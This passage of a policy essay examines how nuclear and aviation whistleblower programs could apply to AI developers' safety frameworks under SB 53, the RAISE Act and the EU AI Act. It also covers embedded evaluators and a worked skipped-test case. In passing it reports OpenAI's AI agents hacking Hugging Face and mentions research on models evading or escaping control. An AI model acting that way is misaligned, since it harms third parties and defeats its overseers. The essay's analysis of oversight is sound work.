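A low substantiation rate may even result from a good policy. The NRC accepts concerns without proof because a worker who has noticed only a strange log entry may be the first person to detect a serious problem. Many such suspicions will turn out to have innocent explanations. The agency could raise its rate by requiring documents at intake, but it would lose some of its best early warnings.

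Other explanations reflect worse on an agency. Its investigators may accept a company's account too readily, or the agency may drop a vague report because nobody called the worker for details. Managers may also repair the fault and tidy the records before an inspector arrives. Gregor said the FAA rejects some complaints because making them does not seem to have put the worker's job at risk. Rejecting a complaint for that reason does not settle whether the aircraft was safe.

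An allegation found "unsubstantiated" can also involve a real problem. Investigators did not substantiate the allegation about slow FAA medical reviews, but Ryan reported that air traffic controllers' medical certificates had been taking an average of 133 days to process. The whistleblower may have been wrong about the number of unfit pilots but right that the medical office could not keep up.

The count of confirmed allegations has a similar weakness, because it treats a late form the same as a damaged reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8* compares an imaginary plant that repeatedly files reports late with one whose reactor lid is held on with duct tape. The second plant could have fewer confirmed allegations and still be far more dangerous. The group, which campaigns on nuclear safety, thinks the most important of the NRC's numbers is how quickly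 it resolves allegations.

### How to find the true allegations an agency missed

The most direct way to estimate how many true allegations an agency misses is to have independent investigators reopen a random sample of the cases it dismissed or did not substantiate. Suppose the agency substantiated 200 of 1,200 allegations and closed the other 1,000. If the investigators reopen 100 of those and find that five were true, the best estimate is that the agency missed 50 true allegations. It therefore found 200 of about 250, or 80 percent.

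With a sample of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for the number missed would run from about 16 to 113, so the agency may have found as many as 93 percent of the true allegations or as few as 64 percent. Even this wide range would be more informative than the substantiation rate. The second investigators would have to start soon after the agency closes a case, before witnesses change jobs or a mechanic replaces the disputed part, and they would have to protect the workers' names as carefully as the first investigators did.

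Auditors can draw a fair sample of rejected cases only if the agency keeps a complete list of them. The Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA office that investigates employee misconduct lacked adequate controls to account for the requests it rejected. The auditors warned that some cases might be overlooked, and the FAA agreed with all 11 of their recommendations.

Auditors could also start from each accident or serious violation and search for earlier allegations about the same factory, plant or practice. Malone found that since 2020 the FAA had closed investigations into unqualified workers doing safety-critical jobs and into missing documentation, issues similar to those investigators suspected in the door-plug blowout. This is a good reason to reopen those cases, but they would show that the FAA missed a warning about that aircraft only if the complaints concerned the same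 work at about the same time. Searching backwards also misses true allegations about hazards that have not hurt anyone, such as the inattention of the guards at Peach Bottom.

Repeat reports, such as Martin Bickeboeller's second complaint about a 787 supplier, are another useful sign. The agencies could publish how often a second allegation confirms a problem they had dismissed or declared fixed. They could also publish how often the result of a closed case changes because an NRC alleger or FAA hotline user objected, since each such change identifies a mistake.

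In the 2024 FAA law, Congress required a peer review of the agency's whistleblower office, according to Schweller (2025), in *Report Details FAA's "Overwhelmed System" for Airline Safety Whistleblowers*. It is unclear whether the review has taken place. Reviewers could reopen a sample of dismissed complaints, and even 50 would give the public some idea of how many of those workers had been right. A review of the office's procedures alone would largely repeat the 2023 audit.

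## Whether an allegation program needs binding safety rules

Both the person who first investigates a complaint and anyone who reopens it after dismissal need a standard to compare the facts with. At the NRC and the FAA, this is usually a regulation, a licence or an approved manual. AI developers have mostly written their own safety frameworks, so the value of an allegation program for AI depends partly on whether it can work without binding rules.

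### The case that it does

Suppose a mechanic reports that a bolt is too loose. If the approved manual specifies how tight the bolt must be, an inspector can settle the matter by measuring it. Without that specification, the mechanic has only an engineering opinion, which the company can counter with the opinions of 20 engineers. The agencies also can't fine a company for conduct that no rule forbids.

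The NRC's procedure supports this argument, since staff have to identify a requirement that someone may have broken before the agency investigates wrongdoing. Rules also affect how much a critic has to prove. When the NRC (2026) revised its Enforcement Policy in February, it repeated its position that compliance with its regulations presumptively assures adequate protection of the public. A worker who thinks a plant is dangerous even though it complies with every regulation has to overcome that presumption.

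AI safety allegations are more likely to resemble Sam Salehpour's dispute with Boeing over the 787's joints than a report of a skipped test. Two competent researchers can read the same test results and disagree about whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. An agency with no rule to apply would have to take a side, probably against a company that knows the model better.

### The case that it does not

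The NRC accepts allegations of "inadequacy" as well as rule-breaking. When its staff substantiate a concern, they must describe both its safety and regulatory significance. A hazard that breaks no rule can therefore count as a confirmed finding.

The agency also acts on such findings. At Palisades, it asked for an independent evaluation, citing a policy statement rather than a violation. In more serious cases it can issue an order, which 10 CFR 2.202 allows it to base on a potentially hazardous condition without alleging a violation.

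An investigation can be useful even if nobody is punished. If an agency finds that an AI developer cut a three-week test to four days, customers, investors and legislators can judge the decision for themselves. The developer may also fix the problem to avoid the publicity.

### Promises that nuclear companies make in writing

The NRC has long experience with safety promises that are not legally binding, called "regulatory commitments." In a regulatory commitment, a company states in official correspondence with the agency that it has agreed or volunteered to take a specific action. Company and NRC staff estimated that each plant made three to ten new commitments a year, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Licensee Commitments* (2011).

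Suppose a plant's owner promises to inspect a certain pump every six months. The legal effect depends on where that promise is recorded. In a notice to reactor owners, the NRC (2000) distinguished three levels:

| Where the promise is | How the owner can change it | What happens if the owner ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence condition | The NRC must approve a licence amendment first | Violation, with a possible fine or order |
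| Safety analysis report | The owner checks the change against 10 CFR 50.59, which determines whether it needs NRC approval | Violation, if the owner departs from the report without following that rule |
| Regulatory commitment | The owner uses its own procedure and tells the NRC when appropriate | Usually at most a Notice of Deviation |

An owner that wants to drop a commitment normally follows guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organization. The owner evaluates whether the change matters for safety or regulation and, if so, informs the NRC. Other changes may appear only in the owner's records. Under a staff instruction from the NRC (2013), the agency's project manager for the plant briefly assesses each reported change and follows up on any safety concern, but the owner does not need the project manager's permission.

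If the owner stops inspecting the pump, the NRC can send a Notice of Deviation, which asks for an explanation and a plan to correct the failure. The NRC classes this as an administrative action, which is milder than a notice of violation. As of the 2011 audit, the agency had sent no Notices of Deviation for broken commitments since 2007.

Owners may have kept nearly all their commitments in those years, but the NRC was not in a good position to know. The auditors found that it did not systematically track commitments and relied on the owners' lists. Its project managers checked a sample every three years. About half of the project managers interviewed said they would not physically inspect whether an owner had kept a commitment, while every branch chief interviewed said project managers should. The 2013 instruction required a sample of at least ten commitments and estimated that each audit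 would take about 60 hours of work. A technician who knows that nobody has checked a pump for months could tell the NRC more than some of these audits would.

NRC staff also disagreed about what a commitment was. Seven used terms such as a "gentleman's agreement" or the "icing on the cake." When the NRC Office of the Inspector General asked 33 people from the agency, the industry and public interest groups, 24 percent thought the NRC could enforce commitments. Of 30 NRC staff, 27 percent thought the agency could base a regulatory decision on a commitment, and some said they would not have approved a particular request without one. In those cases the NRC may have allowed a change at a plant because of a promise the owner was free to withdraw.

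The 2013 instruction requires NRC staff to turn a commitment into a legal obligation, or put it in a document such as the safety analysis report, if they need to rely on it to approve something. Project managers must also check approvals from the previous three years for commitments that should have been binding.

This history weakens the case for doing without binding rules. The NRC can leave many promises voluntary because it can make the important ones compulsory, and owners know that ignoring a request may lead to an order. An AI agency with no power to license or order anything could still receive allegations and publish its findings. But it would depend on the accused developer for evidence, and a developer with something to hide could refuse to provide it. At a minimum, the agency would need a law requiring developers to answer its questions truthfully, even if no law specifies how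 to make a model safe.

### When the company's own document becomes the standard

A middle position is for the government to give the company's own document legal effect without writing the safety rules itself. It can require the company to do what the document promises, or forbid the company from misdescribing what it does.

In the early 1980s, the NRC had to decide how far to take the first approach with users of radioactive materials. These users' licences can incorporate promises from their applications, and some had promised more than they needed to meet the NRC's guidance. In December 1982, an NRC regional office learned that it should not cite a company for breaking such a promise if the company still met the guidance. The headquarters office for nuclear materials objected. In June 1983, the agency decided to cite companies for breaking their licence conditions even when these were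 stricter than the guidance, according to the NRC's *Enforcement of License Conditions in Material Licenses*.

The 1983 policy gives insiders a clear standard, because they only have to compare the company's promises with its practice. But it also exposes a careful company that promised a lot to more penalties than one that promised the minimum. A company that expects this will promise less next time, or use words such as "appropriate" that make a promise hard to break. The NRC can discourage this by refusing a licence to an applicant that promises too little. Where the government doesn't approve a company's written promises, nothing similar stops the company from weakening them.

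Forbidding false descriptions, as 10 CFR 50.9 does for information given to the NRC, has a different gap. It doesn't cover a developer that skips a promised test and publicly admits it. The two approaches therefore work best together, because the duty to follow the document covers open breaches and the ban on false statements covers concealed ones.

### What AI laws make enforceable

The main AI laws relevant to safety frameworks mostly take this middle position:

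| Law | Must a developer follow its framework? | Can it be punished for false statements about it? | Who enforces? | May it rewrite the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | Yes | Yes, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith | State Attorney General | Yes, if it publishes material changes with reasons within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect January 1, 2027 | Yes | Yes | State Attorney General | Yes, on similar terms |
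| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Only the code covers this, and signing it is voluntary | Yes, if it misleads the European Commission in answer to a request | European Commission | Yes, but signatories of the code must tell the Commission |
| US federal law | There appears to be no such duty | Sometimes, under general laws on deception | Federal Trade Commission or Justice Department | Yes |

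SB 53's framework requirements cover companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, and review it at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The law lists subjects for the framework, including how the company sets danger thresholds and manages risks from using models internally, but it doesn't set the thresholds itself. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and described transparency as its means of ensuring safety.

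The duty to comply is still a major change from a voluntary promise. If a company's framework requires a test and the company skips it, the Attorney General can sue without proving that the model was dangerous. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. That is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company covered by the framework duties, so the penalty may deter less than the publicity from a lawsuit. A court could raise the total by counting each missed test as a separate violation.

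Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to model it closely on California's law. The act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Insiders in New York can't use the law until it takes effect in January.

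The EU AI Act comes closest to a binding safety rule. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer cannot remove these duties by editing its own framework. However, the Act describes the duties in general terms, so a claim that a company did too little could again become a dispute between experts.

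Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise to write a safety framework, implement it, keep it up to date and give the Commission's AI Office each new version within five business days of confirming it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act. If a signatory breaks its framework, that is therefore evidence that it may have broken the Act, but it is not automatically an offence. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

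At the US federal level, an insider has to rely on laws written for other purposes. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about something that matters to them, which could include a false claim about safety testing. It generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Knowingly giving a federal agency materially false information can be a crime, as in Boeing's case in aviation. None of these laws obliges a developer to keep a promise about future testing.

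Federal action could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order alone could not repeal SB 53, but a court could strike it down or Congress could override it. If either happened without a federal replacement, most US developers' frameworks would become voluntary again.

### Two framework sentences and one insider

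Suppose a developer covered by SB 53 gives 2,000 employees access to a new model on September 8, 2026. An employee reports that the tests for biological weapons risks covered only an earlier version, and that the testers asked for three weeks but got four days. The tests of the final version finish on September 25.

The result depends on which of these invented sentences is in the developer's framework:

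- **Precise:** "Before more than 50 employees can use a new model, we will complete every test in Appendix A on its final version."
- **Vague:** "We will carry out appropriate testing for biological risks before making a model widely available."

If the framework contains the precise sentence, an investigator needs the access log, the model's version number and the date of the last test. The developer broke its promise on September 8, and California's Attorney General could seek a penalty even if the model later passed every test. The four-day limit and the employee's opinion of the risk hardly matter.

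Small differences in wording can change that result. In a 2013 instruction, the NRC warns its auditors to check whether a company promised to do something, such as revise a procedure, or only to start it, such as by requesting the revision. If the developer had written "begin" instead of "complete", it could have kept its promise by starting every test on the final version just before it gave the employees access on September 8, even though it finished none of them until later.

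If the framework contains the vague sentence, the developer can answer that testing the earlier version was appropriate because the two were almost identical, and that the model was not widely available because 2,000 employees are not the public. It may sincerely believe both claims. The most useful evidence is then the testers' written request for three weeks, which shows that the company's own specialists thought four days was too short. Even so, the Attorney General might need outside experts to argue about the word "appropriate", and could easily lose.

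The employee would have a much better case if the developer had made a precise claim elsewhere. Suppose its published model report states that the developer tested the final version before anyone outside the testing team used it. The access log would show that this was false, and SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. An insider at a company with a vague framework should also compare its model reports and public statements with the records.

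Under either sentence, the European Commission could ask whether the testing was adequate, because the AI Act's duties do not depend on the framework's wording. Its authority to ask would be less certain while only employees used the model, because the duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. New York's law would not cover events in September 2026.

The developer could also have changed the text in time. If it replaced the precise sentence with the vague one on September 1, SB 53 gave it until October 1 to publish the new version and its reasons. On September 8, outsiders might still have been reading a promise the developer had already withdrawn, so an insider needs to record which version was in force on which day. If the precise sentence had been a condition of a nuclear licence, the developer would have needed the regulator's approval before changing it. Under SB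 53 it only has to give a reason, which must be true. If the developer wrote that the tests had become redundant while its managers complained in emails that the tests would delay the launch, the employee could report the explanation as a false statement.

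## Applying these methods to AI developers' safety frameworks

In late 2026, an AI worker who knows about a skipped test or a false statement can report it to several recipients. None of them appears to have a program like the NRC's allegation program, which has technical staff to check each report and fixed steps for handling it.

### Where an AI worker can report

| Recipient | What it can investigate | Main weakness for the worker |
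|---|---|---|
| The developer's internal channel | Any concern, including a breach of the framework | The company investigates itself |
| California Attorney General | Violations of SB 53, including broken frameworks and false statements | No deadline for a result |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone | It does not judge whether a company followed its framework |
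| EU AI Office | Breaches of the AI Act by developers of general-purpose models | Little protection for people who work outside the EU |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Statements that mislead investors | A skipped test matters only if investors would care |

SB 53 gives the clearest protection. Developers may not punish or contractually silence employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has authority to investigate the problem. It does not list journalists or outside safety groups.

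An engineer who builds the product and notices a missing safety test may fall outside this definition. California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a manager. Large developers violate SB 53 when they break their own frameworks, so the older law should cover the engineer's report. Independent contractors have much weaker protection under both laws.

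An employee who suffers retaliation has to sue, because SB 53 doesn't give any agency the role OSHA has in aviation and nuclear cases. The burden of proof is the same as in those cases, and the court can grant a temporary injunction while the lawsuit is pending.

SB 53 also requires large developers to let these safety employees report anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee every month and share the reports at least every quarter with its officers and directors, except any accused in them. Aircraft manufacturers must send the FAA a summary of their employees' reports twice a year, but SB 53 does not require AI developers to send the state anything similar.

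Some developers had internal procedures before the law required them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches to the executive in charge of the policy, and a route to the board if the report concerned that executive. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 placed such reports under the company's general policy on raising concerns and promised to investigate them.

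The EU AI Office opened an encrypted online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional link to a model developer, and the office can reply through the tool. The office can then request documents from the developer or evaluate the model. The EU's directive on protecting whistleblowers has covered the AI Act since August 2, 2026, but it would probably do little for a San Francisco engineer fired by a California company.

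US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would let AI workers take retaliation complaints to the Labor Department, and then to a federal court if the department took too long. Lawmakers called for new AI rules in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher publicly warned that the technology could escape human control, according to Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). The Grassley bill does not appear to have become law, and it is unclear how far it has advanced. Even if it passes, it would mainly protect the worker, and Congress would still have to assign an agency to check the allegation.

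### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Outside evaluators have recently begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They can see some internal records and have the technical skills that the Attorney General's lawyers may lack. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that such teams verify whether companies keep their safety commitments, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the proposal and rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw its evaluators' access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

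In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team's six members can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. But Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes.

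METR's November study examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to disclose the removal, so readers know that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. It is unclear whether an Anthropic employee may bring METR a concern in confidence.

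OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If they are approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Most staff therefore cannot use Apollo as a confidential channel. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

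Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The NRC also looks for evidence beyond an alleger's word, but it can subpoena that evidence, while Apollo depends on what OpenAI lets it see.

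Transluce has a six-week pilot at OpenAI. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce may publish nothing about models OpenAI uses only internally, and that OpenAI can request redactions. However, the complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes. A serious finding would therefore reach directors even if the public never saw it.

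None of the four appears to have the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework. They study questions such as whether training encourages models to evade control. If an employee told them that OpenAI had skipped testing a model for biological weapons risks, they might not have the access needed to investigate.

Employees may also fear talking to outsiders. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the three had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The researchers denied mishandling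 information and wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said the firings had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. But SB 53 doesn't list outside organizations among the protected recipients, so an employee who takes even a true warning to one may lack the law's protection. The same could apply to an employee who warns an outside evaluator working in the developer's offices. Legislators could fix this by adding such evaluators to the protected recipients.

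### Which of the regulators' methods would transfer

The NRC's open intake would transfer well. AI companies' computer systems often record who opens or copies a file, so workers who have to bring proof may expose themselves by collecting it. If the agency accepts concerns without documents, a worker can tell it which log to request. In 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked for something similar, an anonymous route to company boards, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. SB 53 provides parts of the first two routes, but the route to an independent organization is still missing.

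An Allegation Review Board for AI would need at least an investigator, a lawyer and someone who has run model evaluations. The Attorney General could host one, or New York's new oversight office could once the RAISE Act takes effect in January. The NRC's usual 30 days before the first meeting would be too slow if a developer was about to release a model, so the board should meet within a week and have a same-day procedure for urgent dangers. The board could not delay a release as the NRC can delay a licence, but it could tell the developer to preserve its records.

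Referring an allegation back to the company is riskier at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant. The NRC generally does not refer allegations against senior managers, and senior managers at an AI developer often decide whether to release a model. The board could still ask the company about a software fault that nobody had a reason to hide. If the allegation is that a test was skipped, the board should obtain the logs before the company learns what the allegation is.

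Protecting the source would be hardest. If five people run a developer's biological tests, a question about one test on one day would suggest that one of them had complained. The agency could ask for the complete test logs of the developer's last three models so that the disputed test does not stand out. It would be better to collect such logs from every developer on a fixed schedule, because then a request would not suggest that anyone had complained. This works for facts that appear in routine records, but it would not protect someone who reports what a manager said in a meeting of four people.

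Part of the company's answer may be easier to check than in nuclear power. If a developer has kept the exact version of a model, an evaluator can run the missing test on it, whereas an NRC inspector cannot test a valve in the condition it was in last February. The result helps show whether the omission was dangerous, though it does not change whether the company broke its promise. The agency should choose which of the company's claims to check and look at the original logs as well as any summary.

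Closure letters would take little effort. The agency could tell the worker whether the developer had run the test and how the agency knew, without revealing the results. Under SB 53, the monthly updates come from the company, and the law does not require the Attorney General to tell a worker how a case ended. A worker who isn't told cannot point out a mistake if, for example, investigators looked at the wrong model.

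California already punishes false statements about frameworks, and New York will do so from January, so the main gap is in internal records. The NRC's accuracy rule covers records that a plant has to keep, but SB 53 does not require developers to keep a log of every test. A legislature could require an accurate one. SB 53's penalties apply only to the company, so a legislature could also make individuals liable for deliberately falsifying the log, as section 50.5 does at nuclear plants.

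Counting allegations by company would work badly at first. Few developers are large enough for SB 53's framework rules, and a rise from one report to four could come from a single team. From January 2027, the Attorney General must report yearly on employees' reports, but only in anonymized, combined form, which won't show whether one developer has a problem. The NRC's interviews would work better. After the firings at OpenAI, an agency with the NRC's role could have asked 100 of the company's researchers whether they would report a safety concern. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that the three researchers predicted staff would be afraid, and interviews could test that prediction.

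Both the agency and the evaluators inside companies need outside audits. The agency's auditors should reopen a random sample of its closed cases. For the evaluators, the more urgent problem is independence. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it but said pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI still approves its staff and decides what access it gets. In *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposed instead an internal team that reports to the board, is independent of senior management and can receive whistleblowers' concerns. Such a team could quickly check whether a test was skipped, but it would still work for the company.

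### A skipped evaluation, from report to result

Suppose a large developer promises in its safety framework to test the hacking ability of every model's final version before release. The developer releases a model on November 10, 2026. Two days later, an engineer on the evaluation team notices that the last hacking test ran on October 27, although training continued until November 3. The engineer reports that the company skipped the required test.

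An investigator would need these records:

| Record | What it would establish | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework in force on November 10 | Whether the promise applied | Public, unless the company had just changed it |
| Digital fingerprint of the released model | Which version the public received | Release team |
| Evaluation logs | Which version the company tested, and when | Evaluation team |
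| Computing records | Whether another test ran that is missing from the logs | Infrastructure team or cloud provider |
| Release approval and related messages | Who knew, and why they went ahead | Managers and company lawyers |
| Published model report | What the company told the public | Public |

If no log of the hacking test from before November 10 contains the released model's fingerprint, the company probably skipped the test. The cloud provider's records are especially useful because the developer's employees cannot easily alter them.

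A missing test is a breach only if a framework or another commitment required it. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. An insider who reported that as a broken promise would have to identify such a commitment, whereas the engineer in this example has an exact sentence to cite.

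On November 13, the engineer uses the developer's anonymous internal channel. The first update is due within about a month. In the meantime, the company could run the test, find nothing alarming and close the matter as harmless. The test result would be useful for safety, but the company would still have broken its framework, and the public might never hear of the breach.

The engineer could go to an evaluator inside the company. Under Apollo's terms, an engineer without prior approval would lose confidentiality before any substantive conversation. An approved engineer could speak more freely, but Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence before publishing. The test logs would provide that evidence if Apollo had access to them.

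The EU AI Office could request the logs if the company had put the model on the EU market. The office would have to connect the missing test to a duty under the AI Act, and the engineer might have no EU employment protection in the meantime.

The Attorney General is the most promising recipient, because SB 53 makes the broken promise illegal and clearly protects an evaluation engineer. The office can subpoena the records and sue. But its lawyers would have to know which logs to demand and find someone who could interpret them, and the law sets no deadline for them to begin. The claim would most likely stall after a lawyer has read it but before anyone outside the company has compared the two fingerprints.

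An agency with the NRC's methods could work much faster. It might tell the developer on November 16 to preserve all records of its last three releases, hold a board meeting on November 18 and obtain the logs by November 24. An evaluator could then compare the fingerprints in a day and run the missing test on the stored model. By early December the agency could tell the engineer whether the company had skipped the test. Finding out who knew might take many more months, but users would not have to wait for that.

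### Trade secrets, scarce experts and short release cycles

Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The fear is reasonable, since evaluators may later work with a rival and details of how a company trains its models could be very valuable. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that these secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

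Secrecy is a much smaller obstacle when the allegation concerns a broken promise than when it concerns how dangerous a model is. To decide the engineer's case, an agency needs the model's fingerprint, the name of the test and a date, and it can publish its conclusion without describing the training method. In a dispute about how dangerous the model is, the agency should see all the evidence, under a legal duty to protect it, even if the public receives only a summary. SB 53 already lets developers remove trade secrets from their published frameworks, provided they keep the full text for five years.

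Qualified investigators are scarce, and the developers compete to hire them. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once, which would protect secrets but leave fewer evaluators available to each developer. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic, and notes that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and AI companies' employees. An agency could reserve its experts for questions of judgement and leave comparing log entries to ordinary investigators, who can do it after modest training. Similarly, the NRC's criminal investigators rely on engineers only for the technical parts of a case.

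Vague frameworks are harder to apply to an allegation. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies do not usually make structured claims about safety that anyone can cleanly verify. The science of measuring whether a system might escape control is also still young. No intake procedure can turn "appropriate testing" into a precise promise, but an agency could publish each sentence of a framework that it could not apply. If it closed six cases because nobody could tell what a framework required, legislators would have a good reason to demand clearer wording.

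Copying the NRC too closely could make AI oversight too slow. The NRC normally writes to an alleger every 180 days while a case is open, and in that time an AI developer may have replaced the disputed model. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them. An AI oversight agency therefore has to settle the factual question within weeks and let the inquiry into people's motives take longer.

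A late finding can still be useful, because the same managers and procedures will probably produce the next model. If an agency confirmed in April that a developer had skipped a test in November, it could examine the developer's next model before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. METR has already tried reviewing companies in this way in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month.
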